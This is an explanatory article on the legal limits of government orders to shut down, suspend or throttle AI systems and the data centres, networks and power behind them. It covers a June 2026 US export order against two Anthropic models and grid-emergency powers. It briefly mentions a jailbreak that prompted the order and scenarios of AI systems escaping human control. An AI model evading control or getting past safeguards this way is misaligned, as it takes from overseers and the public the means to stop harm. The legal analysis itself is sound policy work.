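# Legal limits on emergency orders to shut down or throttle AI

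## What it means to shut down or throttle AI by government order

A government order to shut down or throttle artificial intelligence (AI) legally requires a company to stop, pause or slow an AI system or the equipment it runs on. A government may want such an order because someone is using a system to break into computers or design a weapon. It may also want one because a system is acting in ways that people can no longer adequately direct or stop, which specialists call loss of control, or because the data centers that run it are drawing more electricity than the grid can spare.

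An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training on large amounts of data. To run the model, the developer or a cloud company loads copies onto specialised processors in data centres. Each user request then triggers a calculation there, called inference. Ordinary software outside the model carries out any actions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model given the task of sending an email produces only a request, and a separate program with access to the mail account sends the message. An agent is a system in which such a program lets the model take many steps in a row with little human supervision. Data centres, chips, cloud services, networks and electricity make up the AI infrastructure, and different companies usually own different parts of it.

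Under the leading US proposal for what politicians and journalists often call a "kill switch", a company would disable or slow a number of technical processes rather than flip a physical switch, according to the German broadcaster DW. Advanced systems also run across many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", in the words of Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Whoever drafts an order has to choose a company to address and a point at which to act.

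### Where an order can act

The narrowest target is a user account. The order goes to the company that manages the logins, usually the developer or a business that has built a service on the developer's model, and that company blocks one person, one customer or one kind of use. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Congressman Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would require large AI companies to keep this ability, along with the ability to stop a system altogether. A blocked user can try to open another account. An order about something else can also lead a company to close an account. Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email in 2025 after a US executive order placed him under sanctions. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, treats these reports as an ambiguous precedent.

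An order against a specific model goes to its developer, which stops serving that model from every machine it controls while its other models stay available. Lawful users lose the service along with dangerous ones, and this can happen even when the government aims at only some users. In June 2026, a US directive to keep foreign nationals away from two models led the developer to disable both for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The developer does not control copies that other people hold. If the weights have leaked or the developer has published them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judged in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that preventing its use then becomes very hard.

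A government can direct its order to the cloud company or data centre owner instead of the developer, though the recipient may know little about what its customer's software does. How precise the order is depends on what the operator can isolate. Shutting down the whole data centre, rather than one customer's servers, also stops everyone else who shares it. In finance, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, this could halt trading systems, settlement, risk calculations and compliance archives. For a sense of scale, SCL's *Data centres* reports that an accidental failure of Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 disrupted banks, government websites, messaging platforms and games companies.

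Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, saw no technological hurdle to restricting AI at data centres, but judged that controls on personal computers lacked even working prototypes. That helps explain why data centres attract lawmakers, including the British MPs whose amendment Computer Weekly describes in *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. But restricting AI at data centres is harder than this suggests, because commercial services keep spare copies in other regions to survive the loss of a site. A-Team Insight warns that after a local shutdown, a distributed service may only get worse while its traffic moves elsewhere.

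A government can also order the firms that carry a data centre's traffic to cut its network links. The model keeps running inside the building but cannot exchange data with anyone outside. Other services on the same connection also go offline. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes in passing that one missed path is enough to defeat the order. To close every path, a government may have to reach many private companies. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in November 2008. Containing it took a voluntary coalition of antivirus firms, internet domain registries and service providers. One participant later said that the coalition could not force members to do anything, because they would quit.

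Finally, a government could order a utility or grid operator to cut or limit the electricity supply. Colgan and colleagues call this option "the least precise and costliest". It may not even stop the machines, since many data centres have their own generators. In October 2026, Combs reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a US order allowed a power distributor to move "large-load customers" onto back-up power if necessary. The order was meant to keep power on for others, and a data centre that obeyed could go on serving AI models throughout. Perez adds that a sudden cut that did work might destroy the logs investigators would need afterwards.

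Perez also lists chips as a possible point of control, but existing export rules govern who may acquire them and do not switch off those already in use. No order at any of these points reverses what an agent has already done, such as sending emails, making payments or changing databases.

### Shutdown, suspension and throttling

A shutdown stops an AI system, data centre or network entirely. A suspension stops a system, or access to it, temporarily, with a restart expected. Throttling reduces a system's computing power, speed, electricity or number of users without stopping it. For example, a government throttles a service by letting it answer only a hundred requests a second instead of a thousand, and suspends it by letting it answer none until the developer repairs a fault.

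The AI Kill Switch Act makes similar distinctions. It would require officials to consider limits on a system's rate of inference, users' access and computing power, and it lists suspension and shutdown separately. The bill also mentions disabling a single capability, and moving dependent operations to a back-up or to an earlier version of the model. None of the usual terms covers disabling a capability, which changes what the system will do but not its speed or who can use it. For a developer whose model is dangerous only in computer hacking, for example, it may be the mildest order available.

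In law, an order's effect matters more than its label. A suspension without an end date is hard to distinguish from a shutdown, and throttling can be severe enough to make the service useless. Courts and customers will want to know how much of the service remains, for whom, and for how long.

### Emergency orders and ordinary recalls

An emergency power is a legal power to act faster, or with fewer checks, than ordinary law allows. Perez collects contrasting examples from US safety law. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close the factory; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when going to court is not practicable.

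Regulators also remove products from use through ordinary procedures. Under the European Union's AI Act, a national authority first evaluates a suspect system. If the system breaks the rules, the authority tells the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most fifteen working days, and steps in itself if the company does not comply. Recalls are often less drastic than the name suggests. When the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, Tesla sent out a software update without taking any cars off the road.

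An order to shut down AI can be compared to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. On 13 March 2019, days after the second of two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) immediately barred the aircraft from flight, except to let planes already in the air land. It had not yet established the cause. Acting this quickly raises the risk of error, so the law usually requires a defined danger, an early review or a time limit. Emergency orders can still last a long time. The FAA lifted this one in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

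### Whose interests are at stake

The developer loses revenue and perhaps its customers' trust, and may believe that the government has misunderstood the technology. The data centre's owner loses rent and may face complaints from tenants who had nothing to do with the AI system. Business customers may have built the model into their own products, or may only run their own systems in the same data centre. Individual users may be inconvenienced or may lose a tool that their work or studies depend on, and if the service carries news or conversation, the order also affects their freedom of expression.

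People in other countries can lose a service because of a decision by a government they cannot vote for. The United States could use sanctions or export controls to disable or degrade a service abroad. Lawfare concluded that contracts and corporate structure can reduce this risk but cannot put an American-owned cloud or AI service beyond the US government's reach.

All of these must be weighed against the harm the system would do to people if it kept running. In about eighty percent of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm that Perez analysed, nobody stopped the system. That figure may be too high, because a database of incidents will include few harms that someone prevented. Still, a law designed only to prevent wrongful orders would leave out the people harmed when a system keeps running.

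### Seven questions a court would ask

Suppose a small company, Tern, serves an AI model from rented servers in a data centre. One Friday evening the energy ministry learns that an unknown person has used the model to break into the control system of a regional electricity company. At nine the minister emails the owner of the data centre, ordering them to cut the power to the east hall, where Tern's servers stand, until further notice. The minister cites no statute and gives no reasons. The hall also houses a hospital's booking system, a payroll firm and a newspaper's website. By ten all of them are offline, and so is a translation service in a neighbouring country that depends on Tern's model.

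The order might be sound on most points and still fail on one. A court would want to know the following.

1. Is there a legal basis? This means a statute or constitutional rule that authorises the order. Energy law may allow the ministry to cut supply when the grid is about to fail. Whether it allows the ministry to cut supply in order to stop one tenant's software is another matter, and if no law does, the order falls without further argument.

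2. Is this an emergency? Statutes differ on how bad things must be, and on whether the harm must already have happened. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a completed incident, which could be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A Korean statute on digital services speaks of preventing imminent harm to life or body. One break-in might satisfy neither test, and it would matter a good deal whether the electricity company had already locked the intruder out.

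3. May the government suspend rights? The newspaper's readers have lost access to information, which human rights treaties protect. The government can argue that the cut is a limitation, a restriction that a right permits at all times if it is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Or it can make a derogation, a formal and temporary suspension of some treaty rights during a public emergency. The minister's email is not a derogation, so the rights apply in full.

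4. Is the order proportionate? Proportionality asks whether a measure has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, is the least restrictive that would work, and does more good than harm. The minister's aim is plainly legitimate. But the ministry could have asked Tern to close the intruder's account or to take the model offline, and the hospital would have noticed nothing. US judges have objected to this sort of breadth under their own rules: after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a federal court blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters".

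5. Was there a hearing? Neither the owner nor Tern had a chance to object, and Tern did not even receive the order. When minutes count, the law may accept a hearing afterwards, and the argument then turns to how soon. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the government five days to answer, with the order in force meanwhile. In that bill the right belongs to the company that receives the order, which would be little help to the payroll firm.

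6. Who pays? The payroll firm did nothing wrong and has lost a day's business, perhaps more. Tern is in a different position if it ignored warnings about its safeguards. The sums can be large and the damage can outlast the order: after the drilling halt rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and, Perez notes, two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

7. When does it end? The expiry of an order is the date on which that one order lapses. A sunset clause does something else, ending the law behind the order on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Perez proposes that every emergency order against AI infrastructure should lapse after a short period unless the government shows afresh that it is necessary, and should specify the conditions for a restart. "Until further notice" gives the hospital no date to plan around, and it does not tell Tern what it would have to fix.

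## Legal authority, and the 2026 order against two Anthropic models

A government needs a legal basis for every order it gives a private company, even in a crisis. The leading American case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to halt steel production, so he ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Congress had considered giving the government power to seize plants in 1947 and rejected the idea. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress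 has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has ruled it out.

An emergency order may fail in court even if the official who issued it can cite a statute. During the Covid-19 pandemic the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, barred landlords in most of the country from evicting tenants who could not pay. It relied on a 1944 law that lets officials make rules to stop disease from spreading between states, and that mentions fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination and similar measures. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the moratorium, with three justices dissenting. The majority reasoned that the law's examples showed what kind of measure Congress had in mind. It also expected Congress to speak clearly before an agency could claim a power of vast economic and political significance, a principle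 lawyers call the major questions doctrine.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. The Act allows a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate" imports and exports, among many other things. President Trump had used it to put tariffs on goods from nearly every trading partner. The Act's long list of powers does not mention tariffs, and the government could find no other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax.

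The six disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied it and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough. Because only three justices supported the major questions part of the opinion, it does not bind lower courts, and a company fighting an emergency order cannot count on it.

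### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

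Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy, and News Times published their account as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

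A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian visiting New York and any Anthropic employees who were Canadians on temporary visas. Americans in the United States could still use Fable 5 under the order. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

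Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic also regained access. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

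The withdrawal had conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, from a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

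### The two accounts of the reasons

The fullest version of the government's case came from David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, as reported by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In his account, the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Sacks considered the danger grave and referred to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Politico also reported that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

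In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified before a House committee. He denied that the order rested on a phone call from Amazon and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026).

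Anthropic disputed the danger from the start. On 12 June it said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

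By 30 June the company had tested older and weaker models, including some of its competitors', and reported that they could find the same flaws. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's reliance on the center. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but Kessler cited no findings in the exchange that S&P Global reported.

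### What Lutnick relied on

The June order was an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. Such a letter binds its recipient at once and in private, whereas a general control normally appears as a published rule. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often ahead of a public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June order was broader than these earlier letters.

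Lutnick cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the bureau issues under that Act. Both expressly allow the government to proceed by notifying a single company, so the order's form is not its weak point. Under either provision, though, the government has to show that the models are items export law covers and that letting someone use them is an export.

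### Whether a model is a controlled item

The regulations cover commodities, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Model weights fit this category best, since whoever holds them can run the model. A Biden administration rule added the weights of advanced models to the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it.

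A model that customers reach over the internet is harder to classify. The June order was the first in which Commerce treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick did not say which other items people would need the models to develop or use. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996.

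The government's case does not depend on either model being on the control list, because the bureau can apply section 744.22(b) to any item within the regulations. Rozenshtein offers a second argument for the government, that a model's output may itself be technology. If a reply contains the information someone needs to build or use a controlled hacking tool, the provider has handed over controlled information, wherever the weights are.

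Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without mentioning any class of output. Most of what a foreign law firm or student asks Fable 5 for has nothing to do with hacking tools. The essay also argues that Anthropic could plausibly rely on an exception for software that a company has already disseminated widely.

### Whether remote use is an export

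Lutnick's order applied both by territory and by nationality. A territorial export means sending or taking an item out of the country. When a customer in Oslo uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers, the weights stay where they are. The nationality rule covers "deemed exports". Anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. An engineer who shows restricted chip designs to an Indian colleague in the next office may therefore need a licence for India. The most contested point in the case is whether a chatbot's user receives a "release" in this sense.

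Commerce has answered similar questions for cloud companies in advisory opinions, which are letters replying to one company on stated facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that selling computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The provider also does not have to ask about customers' nationality. In January 2011 the bureau added that a cloud company's foreign technicians do not receive a deemed export of customers' data when they maintain its servers. They would still need a licence to see other controlled technology, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.

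The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with foreign customers who ran an application on an American server without downloading it. The bureau found no export of software and therefore no basis for a licence requirement, even where the customers were foreign government bodies and the application contained restricted encryption.

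Anthropic's customers look much like these, since they send text to a server and get text back without ever seeing the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that in a 2016 rule the bureau refused to treat potential access to technology as a release. If that reasoning holds, Commerce had no authority over foreigners' ordinary use of the two models, which is what the order stopped.

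The opinions leave the government some room to argue. The company that requested the 2009 opinion could not see what its customers were running, and the bureau warned that different facts might bring different obligations. Anthropic, by contrast, supplies the capability itself and monitors how people use it. In 2014 the bureau also wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though no software was exported. That remark considerably strengthens Commerce's position if a model's answers can be technology.

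Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay argues that the possibility of laborious extraction has not counted as a release before. Skilled people can work back from a program's object code, the form that a computer executes, to something like its source code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule.

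Many members of Congress seem to have assumed that the power did not exist. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, stated that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access". In January 2026 the House passed its version of the bill by 369 votes to 22. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, stated that the bureau did not consider cloud services to be exports at that time.

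The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the U.S. House passed it, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access as well as exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, where the Secretary finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A foreign customer's use of Fable 5 would fit that definition almost exactly if the model is a controlled item. The bill was still pending when the June order ended.

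Mayer Brown reads the bill as a legislative judgement that Commerce needs more authority to reach remote access. The situation faintly resembles *Youngstown*, but in 1947 Congress had refused the power that Truman later claimed, whereas in 2026 one chamber had voted to grant Commerce more. A bill that has not become law is also weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018, and some who voted for it may only have wanted to remove doubt about Commerce's existing authority.

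### Whether a rule on military intelligence can reach every foreigner

The Bureau of Industry and Security's Section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers*, dates from 2021 and is aimed at foreign military intelligence. Paragraph (b) lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of serving or reaching military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. The bureau reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

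Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk has a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the firm calls the step from that finding to covering every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose, "without precedent".

The government can reply that the rule reaches the listed countries' intelligence services "wherever located", and covers diversion as well as direct sale. A Russian military intelligence officer can open an account from Norway with a false identity, and Anthropic has admitted that it could not verify nationality in real time. On this view, every foreign account is a possible channel for diversion, and only a requirement that covers them all will prevent it.

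That argument would also justify restricting Americans, since the same officer could pose as a Texan, yet the order left Americans free to use Fable 5. If the risk of diversion justifies requiring a licence for every foreigner, the list of countries has no effect. In the eviction case the Supreme Court treated a list of examples as a limit on the general words beside it, and a judge could treat this list the same way.

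### The review that Commerce did not make

The power in *50 U.S.C. § 4817*(b)(1) extends only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", though the section looks better suited to a worldwide order because it names no target countries. Subsection (a) requires the President to lead a regular process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and other agencies to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must also include public notice and comment.

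Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Lutnick wrote. The bureau had asked for public comment in November 2018 on a list of candidate technologies that included artificial intelligence, but that request covered the whole field rather than two specific products. Four House members, two from each party, raised this with Lutnick on 18 June. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks whether the department followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority to bypass it. One of the four was Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

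Kessler's testimony in July partly answered them. Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the bureau does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter.

This answer is sound under section 744.22(b), where the bureau may act alone. It does not meet the objection under section 4817, where the other agencies take part earlier, when the government decides which technologies the section covers. The government can argue that Congress allowed interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so that Commerce could act before the slower work was finished. But in the statutory sentence that contains this phrase, interim controls are one way of controlling technology that the process has already identified.

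A second limit in section 4817 bars the Secretary from using this power over any technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which contains IEEPA's ban on controlling "informational materials." The Harvard Law Review essay describes that ban as a feature of IEEPA that the export regulations lack, but Congress wrote it into section 4817 through this cross-reference. Nobody has settled whether a model or its answers count as informational materials, though Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the order, argues that they do.

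### The case for the order

The best argument for the order's legality starts with the breadth of the 2018 Act. Congress gave the executive wide authority over exports and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, set no expiry date. The President does not have to declare an emergency before using it, and the text provides for Commerce to write to a single company. The Act's central power is to require licences for exports, whereas in *Learning Resources* the government claimed a power to tax under a statute that never mentions one.

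Hostile intelligence services want hacking tools, and a model that can help to make them is a source of controlled information. That information reaches a foreigner whenever a foreign user receives a dangerous answer. Officials cannot say in advance which answers will be dangerous, and the provider cannot tell which users are foreign, so a narrower order would still let controlled information reach foreigners. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer finds the government's case persuasive for a similar reason. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and argue over the technical merits afterwards. Rozenshtein is more guarded. He calls the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face but doubts that it covers all remote use.

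The argument is strongest for the model weights. An order that barred Anthropic from sending them abroad or showing them to foreign staff would have stayed close to what export controls have always done, though the question of identification under section 4817 would remain. The argument is weakest for ordinary customers, because a court would have to treat every answer as a potential export and every foreigner as a potential spy. A judge who accepted the argument for weights but rejected it for customers could have upheld part of the order and left Fable 5 online.

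Other powers would also have had drawbacks. The Treasury already uses IEEPA to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but IEEPA requires a declared emergency over a foreign threat, and the ban on controlling informational materials applies there too. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead identify the worrying technical features and publish a control on every model that has them. That would take longer and would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

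The order affected the industry whether or not it would have held up in court. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that developers now knew about the bureau's "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if they ignored the route set out in the executive order. A developer that hands over its next model early for that reason will never find out whether Commerce had the power to require it to do so.

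## Existing powers over electricity, networks and AI services

Lutnick used export law against Anthropic, but governments also have powers to act urgently over AI services and the electricity and networks that AI models depend on. Legislators wrote most of these laws to address other dangers, such as blackouts, wars and the misuse of personal data.

| Power | Trigger | Who gives the order | Use so far |
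|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) (US) | War, or a sudden electricity shortage | Secretary of Energy | 39 events from 2000 to October 2026 |
| Senate Bill 6 (Texas) | Grid emergency | Grid operator, through the local utility | Cut-off conditions on two data centres in 2026 |
| Communications Act, section 706 (US) | War or threat of war for cables; any national emergency for radio | President | Second World War |
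| Communications Act 2003, section 132 (UK) | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | Secretary of State, through the regulator Ofcom | No known use |
| AI Act, Article 79 (EU) | AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | National authority | Available since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | General-purpose model that breaks the rules or poses a systemic risk | European Commission | Available since August 2026 |
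| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 58 (EU) | Unlawful use of personal data | National data protection authority | ChatGPT in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025 (Italy) |
| Online content laws (Indonesia, Malaysia) | Prohibited content | Communications ministry or regulator | Grok in 2026 |

### Federal orders to the grid

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the US Secretary of Energy order temporary changes to how the grid runs during a war or on finding an emergency. The emergency may come from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, "or other causes". The Secretary can then require whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity would best meet it. In *Federal Power Act* (2026), the Congressional Research Service counted 39 events since 2000 in which the Department of Energy had used the power, 23 of them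 caused by weather. Until 2025 the orders either kept particular power stations running or connected the main Texas grid to its neighbours.

In January 2026 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told grid operators across the country that the Department of Energy would use the section in a new way, by ordering customers' backup generators into service in an emergency if ordinary power stations could not meet demand. The first such order, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): ERCOT 202-26-01* (2026), went to the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, on 24 January and lasted three days. The department issued similar orders to six other operators that winter, and seven more orders over the summer.

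The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), for example, let the grid operator PJM direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort before it started cutting customers off. PJM serves all or part of thirteen eastern states and Washington, D.C. On 17 May, in unusually hot weather, it forecast that its reserves would fall below 5,800 megawatts at the next day's peak. It asked for an order, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed one on 18 May. The order exempted hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment plants and similar sites. It required PJM to report within a day which generators it had called on, and it lapsed at the end of 20 May.

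The order did not require any data centre to stop computing. It also gave PJM no power to find out what software a customer was running, or to treat one data centre differently because of it. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much operators have used the backup generators.

A more aggressive Secretary might try to use section 202(c) to cut off a data centre that was running a dangerous model. The decision in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) makes that difficult. In 2025 the Department of Energy ordered a coal-fired power station in Michigan to stay open just before its planned closure, which the state regulator and the regional grid operator had both approved. On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the section covers only "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity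 supply" that needs immediate action by the department rather than the states. The department nevertheless issued another order for the same plant in November, which is listed in its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

On the court's reading of section 202(c), a model that breaks into banks does not create an emergency, however much harm it does, because it does not cause an electricity shortage. The government would have a better case against a model that was attacking power stations, since the attack could cut supply. The government could also cite the Congressional Research Service, which reads the section as covering almost any temporary change to the electricity system.

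Even so, Wright would be asking a court to treat a power to require the delivery of electricity as a power to forbid it. The Research Service found no published order requiring even a power station to reduce its output. Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system fast enough. They thought the realistic option would be to go to court if the companies involved would not act voluntarily. They also pointed to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup power.

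### Cutting supply to data centres

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) covers new or expanded sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's utility commission can lower. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the other reserves it can buy, it may have the local utility require such a site either to run its backup generators or to use less power, if those generators can cover at least half the site's demand.

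The Act goes further for large customers that connect to the high-voltage network after 2025. Before connecting one, the utility must install the equipment needed to reduce that customer's supply during a "firm load shed", when the operator deliberately blacks out some customers to protect the rest of the grid. Some critical industrial and natural gas sites are exempt. The customer cannot refuse the reduction, although the utility must consult it where feasible.

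Data centres that share a connection with an existing power station face the strictest terms. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes an order of 24 July 2026 about a 260-megawatt AI data centre that Google and others plan to build beside a wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. The utility commission approved the project on condition that the data centre could disconnect completely from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without payment. Another data centre at the same wind farm already had this obligation.

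The developers argued that ERCOT was counting the wind farm's capacity twice. They also warned that abrupt shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission replied that if only one data centre disconnected, the other would absorb the wind power the grid needed. It treated the risk to the hardware as a commercial trade-off the companies had accepted for a faster connection. It conceded only that ERCOT should give an hour's notice "when practicable".

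For a data centre with no other source of power, this would amount to a suspension. Most of the other electricity rules only throttle a site, because they reduce what it takes from the grid and let it make up the difference with its own power. In either case, ERCOT can act only to protect the grid and must restore supply when the emergency ends. An official could not use any of these rules to stop a dangerous model when the grid had plenty of electricity.

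Rules like these may also make a power cut less useful against a dangerous model. White & Case expects the 30-minute rule to encourage developers to invest in long-lasting batteries and in private grids separate from the public one. The wider site in the Texas case is already due to have 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines.

PJM proposed its own version in 2026. New data centres of 50 megawatts or more would lose power first in a shortage unless they brought their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. On 9 October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, rejected most of the plan. The commission found that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*,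 2026).

That ruling concerned customers who had brought different amounts of generation to the grid. A grid operator would find it even harder to justify singling out one data centre because of the AI model it hosts, since the model does not affect how much electricity is available.

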